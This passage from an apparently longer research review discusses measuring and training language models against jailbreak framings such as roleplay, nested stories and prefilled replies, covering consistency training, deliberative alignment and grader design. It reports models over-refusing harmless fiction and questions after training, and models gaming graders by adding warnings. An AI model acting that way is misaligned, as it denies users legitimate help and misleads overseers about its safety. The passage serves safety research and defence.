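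Graders would ask two questions about each answer: whether it contains operational detail that it should have left out, and whether it leaves out help that it could safely have given. Counting withheld detail instead of refusals gives a safe completion the credit it deserves. The researchers could then work out *d′* and *c* at each level of talk. Suppose a model produced these results:

| Level of talk | Withheld when it should have | Withheld when it shouldn't have | *d′* | *c* |
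|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Nested hypothetical | 60% | 1% | 2.58 | 1.04 |
| Debate about the rule | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |

A refusal rate alone would not show that debates are a worse problem for this model than nested hypotheticals. The model gives away the most in nested hypotheticals, but only because it is more lenient there. It still separates sincere requests from pretexts as well as it does when people ask plainly, so a stricter threshold for nested stories would fix most of the problem. In debates it can barely separate them, so a stricter threshold would just turn away more people who want to talk about the rule.

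The two versions of a request should be about equally long, so that length doesn't affect the comparison. Answers about the same subject tend to succeed or fail together, so the margin of error should reflect 40 subjects, not 24,000 answers. The researchers would also need to keep some subjects private, or developers could train on the whole test.

The grader needs the most care, because a frame that fools the assistant may fool the grader too. Suppose a model reveals too much in 10% of its answers to plain requests and 10% of its stories. If the grader catches 95% of these failures in plain answers but only 60% in stories, the model will seem to fail 9.5% of the time on plain requests and 6% in stories, so stories will look safer. One check is to grade the same answer for operational detail twice, once with the user's messages and once without. If the mark changes, the grader is responding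 to the frame.

People should also check a random sample of answers from every level of talk, without knowing which model wrote them. An overall agreement figure isn't enough. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 as the grader, but its safety rubric had matched human judgments in 79.3% of 150 conversations with GPT-4o as the grader. Agreement can also fall sharply on difficult material. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, two OpenAI models agreed on 92.0% of 2,490 prompts, while a pair from different companies agreed on only 75.9% of a smaller and harder set. Answers involving nested stories and debates about rules are likely to be among the hardest to grade, so they should get more human checking than answers to plain requests.

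## Training a model to ignore some frames and heed others

If a model refuses a plain request but grants the same request inside a story, its developer can try to train it to respond to the story as it would to the plain request. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

*Consistency training* uses pairs of prompts. One is a plain request, and the other is the same request inside a *wrapper*, which is extra text that the researchers have decided should make no difference. The wrapper might be a roleplay or a long list of harmless requests with a harmful one hidden among them. The model already responds well to the plain request, so its response can serve as the training example for the wrapped version and nobody has to write one.

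Training a model on its own responses also avoids copying an older model's faults. In a related experiment, the researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash not to agree with users' mistaken opinions. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when the example answers came from the much older GPT-3.5, but only to 89.1% when they came from Gemini itself.

### Matching the model's outputs

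The first form of consistency training, which James Chua and colleagues devised earlier, works on what the model writes:

1. The model responds to the plain request, for example by refusing to write a phishing email.
2. The developer attaches that response to the wrapped request.
3. Training makes the response more probable when the model reads the wrapped request.

If *y* is the response and *y*ₜ is its *t*-th word, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

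loss = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | wrapped request, earlier words of *y*)

When the model gives a word of the refusal a probability of 0.1, that word adds 2.3 to the loss. Once the probability has risen to 0.9, the word adds only 0.1.

### Matching internal activations

The second form works on what happens inside the model before it writes anything. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents each word as a list of numbers, called *activations*. Irpan and colleagues record these for the plain request, then train the model to produce similar ones for the wrapped request. If *h* stands for the activations at layer *l* and word *t*, the loss is

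loss = average over *l* and *t* of ‖*h*(wrapped) − *h*(plain)‖²

For instance, if the plain activations were (1, 2) and the wrapped ones (1.5, 1), the squared distance would be 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. The plain activations come from the model as it was before training, so training changes only the wrapped ones.

The two prompts differ in length, so the researchers compare activations only over the ending they share. If the wrapper comes first, that ending includes the request. But if the wrapper also adds text after the request, the shared ending may be only the marker that closes the prompt, which leaves far fewer activations to compare in training.

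### Results on Gemini and Gemma

To build the training set, Irpan and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in several ways and kept the cases in which a model refused the plain version but answered the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They then measured how often each model answered wrapped harmful requests and how often it answered harmless requests that look harmful. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its step-by-step reasoning turned off.

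| Training | Harmful answered (ClearHarm) | Harmful answered (WildguardTest) | Harmless answered (XSTest) | Harmless answered (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Matching outputs | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Matching activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

Matching outputs stopped nearly all the attacks in ClearHarm, but the model also began refusing about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. The drop on XSTest is less certain, because it amounts to about ten answers out of 86. The automatic grader was also less reliable on harmless requests. When the researchers checked difficult cases by hand, they agreed with 91% of its judgments about harmful answers but only 79% of those about wrongful refusals.

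Results varied considerably across the four Gemma models. On Gemma 2 27B, matching activations cut the share of harmful requests answered in ClearHarm from 71.3% to 13.5%, with no loss on harmless ones. On Gemma 3 27B, it cut that share only from 76.4% to 56.3%. Matching outputs cut it to 11.0% and reduced the share of WildJailbreak requests answered from 97.1% to 89.4%.

How the researchers chose their examples probably explains much of the harm to honest users. They kept only requests that the model had refused when asked plainly, so every example response was a refusal. Because the examples included no roleplay that deserved an answer, a model could do well in training by refusing every roleplay. Irpan and colleagues expected adding harmless examples to fix this, but they didn't test it.

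### Correcting the model's own answers

Output matching trains a model on a fixed set of responses, which it may memorise without learning to ignore wrappers in general. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed the procedure so that the model trains on its own current responses.

They start with two copies of a model. The student reads the wrapped request and writes a response. The teacher, which never changes, reads the plain request and works out how likely it would have been to write each word of the student's response. The penalty for each word is

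*δ*ₜ = log *p*(student writes *y*ₜ | wrapped request) − log *p*(teacher writes *y*ₜ | plain request)

with both probabilities also depending on the words before it. Suppose the student opens with "Sure" at a probability of 0.6, and the teacher would have done so at 0.03. The difference in logs is about 3, so training makes that opening less likely. Averaged over many responses, this measures how far the student's behaviour has drifted from the teacher's (statisticians call it the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence).

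Han and colleagues also used a harder test, in which they trained a separate model to attack each model, with up to 40 attempts at each of 83 harmful requests. The attacker succeeded on 94% to 100% of the requests against models without defensive training, and on no more than 1.2% against models trained with the new method. Their paper gives conflicting figures for ordinary output matching, but in the detailed results the attacker succeeded on 16.9%, 12.0% and 0% of the requests against the three models.

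That last zero is less impressive than it looks, because output matching also cut gpt-oss-20b's score on a mathematics test from 90.6% to 6.8%, leaving the model hardly able to do anything. With the new method, it still scored 88.4%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the researchers used a learning rate ten times higher for output matching, and larger updates can do more damage. The new method also lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the same test from 80.8% to 59.2%, which is too large a drop to call minimal degradation.

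### Four things to match

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares two new methods with matching outputs and matching activations. One new method matches the model's *attention*, the weight it gives each earlier word as it processes text. The other matches the intermediate results of the processing step that follows attention in each layer.

Averaged over five open models, matching attention reduced successful attacks the most, though matching activations did about as well. Irpan and colleagues found the opposite on Gemini, where matching outputs was clearly better. The results differ even on the same model, Gemma 3 27B. Gautam and colleagues report that attacks from ClearHarm succeeded 49% of the time before output matching and 51% afterwards, whereas Irpan and colleagues had earlier recorded a fall from 76.4% to 11.0%. Gautam and colleagues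 updated only a small set of added parameters, which may partly explain the difference. A developer can't yet assume that a result from one model or training set-up will hold for another.

Output matching did better when the problem was in how a whole response or conversation unfolded. It completely stopped attacks in which someone writes the first few words of the model's reply for it. It also stopped Gemma from producing distressed-sounding text after a user repeatedly rejected its answers. But training Gemma to stay calm and keep helping under pressure also raised its rate of answering disguised harmful requests from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues conclude that training on one problem can make another worse when the two call for opposite behaviour.

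A more basic risk is that a model can be consistently wrong. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave open models various faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The training usually reduced the exploitation of loopholes in a task. But it reduced agreement with users' mistakes in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and more often increased it. Their explanation is that consistency training weakens faults that appear under only some conditions and strengthens those that appear under most. By that reasoning, a model that already refuses to discuss phishing with anyone would probably refuse more firmly after the training.

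### When the frame is part of the request

All these methods depend on someone correctly deciding that the wrapper is irrelevant. The wrapper is irrelevant when a user asks for a story that must contain a complete phishing email, so the model's response to a direct request for the email is a good guide to whether it should write it. The rest of the response can differ. If the model only repeats the refusal it would give to the direct request, it doesn't help the novelist, when it could have written the scene with a line or two of the email.

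Suppose a user asks why phishing succeeds. Someone who builds training pairs automatically might mistake this question for a disguised request for a phishing email and pair it with the plain request. Training on that pair would teach the model to refuse a question that banks answer on their own websites. The loss wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it measures only how different the two responses are and would fall steadily as the model learned to refuse both.

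An example that Han and colleagues present as a success comes close to this. The plain request was for a phishing script, and the wrapped one for a film scene in which a fraudster deceives a victim. The model trained with output matching began writing the scene. The model trained with the new method refused and encouraged the user to make a film about something positive. If the scene needed a script that a fraudster could read out over the phone, it was right to withhold that script. But many films show fraud without teaching it, and a screenwriter given this reply would reasonably conclude that the assistant won't help with crime films.

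### Putting the same wrappers on harmless requests

One remedy is to use each wrapper on both harmful and harmless requests, so that the model can't choose its response from the wrapper alone. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, put seven wrappers on 250 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. They trained models to restate the plain request before responding to it.

This wasn't enough by itself, and their models still refused far too much. So they added two terms to the loss. Both use a score *s*, which is positive when the model is leaning towards a refusal and negative when it is leaning towards an answer. The first term is the variance of *s* across different wrappings of one request, which is zero when the model leans the same way every time. The second, called an *anchor*, pushes the average score in the right direction by at least a margin *m*:

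- for a harmful request, max(0, *m* − average *s*)
- for a harmless request, max(0, *m* + average *s*)

If *m* is 5 and a harmless request gets scores of 4, 4 and 4, the first term is zero but the anchor is 9. Without the anchor, training would not penalize a model that refused that request every time. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show how much the anchor matters.

| Added to the loss | Reworded harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
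|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.1% | 25.7% |
| Sameness only | 51.2% | 74.5% |
| Anchors only | 50.6% | 48.7% |
| Both | 46.7% | 17.4% |

With both terms, the model refused twice as many harmful requests as before and fewer harmless ones. But it still refused fewer than half of the harmful requests, and the same method raised wrongful refusals on Llama and Mistral models by 8 and 12 percentage points.

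Every wrapper in this study leaves the request unchanged, so the model learns that a roleplay can surround a good or bad request, but not that it can make a bad request good.

### A training set with two kinds of pair

To learn which frames to heed, a model needs training pairs, each made up of a plain request and a framed version of it. The model should treat the two requests differently only if the frame changes what the user is asking for, so it needs some pairs where the frame does this and some where it doesn't. Here are four pairs about phishing that all use a story as the frame.

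| Plain request | Framed request | Does the frame change the content? | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete phishing email | A story that includes the complete email | No | Withhold the email both times |
| A complete phishing email | A story about a clerk who hesitates over an email | Yes | Withhold the email, but write the story |
| The warning signs of phishing | A story in which a trainer explains the warning signs | No | Answer both |
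| The warning signs of phishing | A story in which a trainer writes out a full specimen | Yes | Answer the first, but withhold the specimen in the second |

The model has to withhold something in only two of the four stories, so the word "story" doesn't help it decide whether to withhold. The developer would write four similar pairs for news reports and four for debates about the rule, making 12 pairs per subject, or 240 pairs for 20 subjects.

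The loss that Wu and colleagues use could be adapted to this set. The sameness term would apply only to pairs in which the content is unchanged, while the anchors would apply to every request. The score would have to be changed to measure whether the response contains the operational detail. Wu and colleagues calculate it from the words that typically open a refusal or an answer, but a story that leaves out the email opens like any other story.

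Some evidence suggests that pairs with different content help. *Safety for Whom?* trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other questions about politics. Without harmless counterparts in the training data, the model refused 32.94% of the harmless requests in a separate set of pairs. Adding about 5,000 harmless counterparts cut this to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful requests fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. The paired requests shared a topic but asked for different things, and the study didn't vary the frame. Nobody has yet shown that one training set can teach a model to ignore some frames and heed others.

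### Who would label the pairs

Each pair needs two judgments. A fraud investigator is better placed than a novelist to judge which content would help a criminal, but the novelist knows more about what the framed request needs. The developer's policy staff would then decide how much risk is acceptable. It would help if the novelist and the investigator each wrote down the minimum a satisfying answer must contain before seeing the other's view, since this would show whether they disagreed about what the story needs or about how dangerous the content is.

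The novelist and the investigator would probably agree about the newspaper question and the plain request for an email. They might well disagree about a thriller whose reader is meant to be fooled along with the clerk. The novelist could argue that two lines won't fool anyone, while the investigator could point out that an email convincing enough to fool the reader could also be sent to a real clerk. They would also argue about general explanations, which can help a thief without including any wording.

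Adding more labellers might not settle these cases. *Safety for Whom?* describes the boundary between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information as a choice for whoever deploys the model, and calls for such choices to be transparent and accountable. A developer could record disputed pairs, publish the decision on each, and leave the most disputed ones out of training.

Some disputes would be easier to settle if labellers could also choose a safe completion, which is roughly what *OpenSafeIntent* recommends for dual-use requests. The novelist and the investigator might both accept a thriller scene with four lines of the email, though neither would accept the other's first choice.

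### Reasoning over written rules

A developer can also give a model the rule and train it to work out how the rule applies. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced this method with o1, the company's first reasoning model. Earlier methods used written rules only to choose or grade training examples, so the model had to infer the rules from those examples.

OpenAI first trained the model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then trained the model on reasoning written with access to the rules, but removed the rules from the prompts, as it later did for safe completions. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to reward answers that a second model, given the rules, scored highly.

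In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for help in avoiding the police and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request, identifies the trick, finds the rule that applies and refuses. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted more disguised harmful requests than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless ones. It also said the training carried over well to unfamiliar situations.

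Others soon adopted the approach. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work in which simple reasoning examples made models about as safe as elaborate ones did, so some of the benefit may not depend on long deliberation.

Learning to reason about rules doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used larger reasoning models to teach small ones to reason about rules. The small models learned the style of reasoning but kept some of their old unsafe behaviour, even after reinforcement learning. When the researchers drew eight responses to each harmful request, many of the requests that had first produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one more than half the time. Attacks succeeded 28% to 35% less often on average when the researchers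 chose the response whose internal activations least resembled the original model's. The small models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the problem may be less severe in leading models.

The method used to train a model's reasoning also matters. Ferrao and colleagues trained classifiers to state the intent behind a prompt. In tests, reinforcement learning was especially good at correcting false alarms about harmless prompts, while classifiers trained to choose the better of two readings of a prompt more often caught cover stories. A developer who wants a model to ignore some frames and heed others may therefore need both methods.

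### Frames the model hasn't seen

A model trained on stories, news reports and debates might get a request from a museum preparing a display about fraud. The museum might want a label explaining how phishing works, or a complete phishing email to hang on the wall.

Consistency training could help the model treat the display as one more wrapper to ignore. That would be useful when the request is for the specimen but harmful when it is for the label, because the method doesn't help the model tell the two requests apart. The training set with both kinds of pair at least teaches the model that a frame can matter. Whether the model would apply this to museums depends on whether it had learned to judge a request by what the answer would contain or had only learned the right responses for three familiar frames. The developer could find out by leaving all the debates out of training and then testing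 the model on them.

Existing results cover only half of this question. Wu and colleagues tested their models on 15 kinds of attack that were absent from training, and the attacks' average success rate across three models fell from 47.2% to 12.4%. They didn't test harmless requests in the same unfamiliar frames, so the models may have become more likely to refuse any request in an unfamiliar frame. This is plausible because *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) found that rewording prompts without changing their meaning caused new wrongful refusals about as often as new unsafe answers. No single kind of rewording was responsible, which is a reason to train and test on many frames instead of fixing one at a time.

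A written rule has an advantage here because it can refer to the content directly. A model that has learned "don't supply a complete phishing email, whatever the setting" can apply the rule to a request for a museum exhibit even if it saw no museums in training. But the rule has to be right, because a model given one that permits educational uses may reason carefully and still supply the email. Models can also justify ignoring a good rule by inventing an innocent purpose for the request. More examples of careful reasoning, rather than a better rule, worked best against that.

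Han and colleagues also used their procedure to make models mention relevant safety facts, such as the danger of giving whole cherry tomatoes to a toddler. They gave the fact only to the teacher, so the student learned to mention it unprompted. A developer could combine the methods by similarly giving the teacher a written rule about frames, along with both kinds of pair, and training the student to respond as though it had been given the rule.

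### Learning the grader's cues

A model can score well in training without learning the distinction its developer had in mind, most simply by relying on an accidental pattern in the examples. Suppose a developer collects 100 stories, 90 of which ask for a complete email, and 100 questions about news coverage, 10 of which do. A model that withholds something from every story and answers every question will be right 180 times out of 200. But it will wrongly withhold something from the clerk's story, and it will supply a complete email when a question about newspapers asks for one. In the balanced set above, the same approach would be right only half the time.

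The grader can create other shortcuts. If it marks answers more leniently when they include a warning, training will teach the model to add warnings, and the measured failure rate will drop even though the model discloses as much as before.

Using the same grader for training and testing hides this kind of problem. Pathmanathan and Huang used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, both to reward their models and to judge them, so the models could have scored as safer partly because they learned to satisfy Llama Guard. A grader may also not cover the distinction being taught. *Safety for Whom?* points out that Llama Guard's category for elections covers only false information about how elections work. A developer therefore can't use it to check whether a model has learned to separate political manipulation from an ordinary question about a candidate.

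A developer can look for shortcuts by changing one thing at a time in a question or answer. Adding a warning to an unsafe answer shouldn't improve its score, and changing the frame of a harmless question from a newspaper to a story shouldn't make the model refuse it. The final test should use a different grader from the one used in training, and people should read the answers where the two graders disagree.
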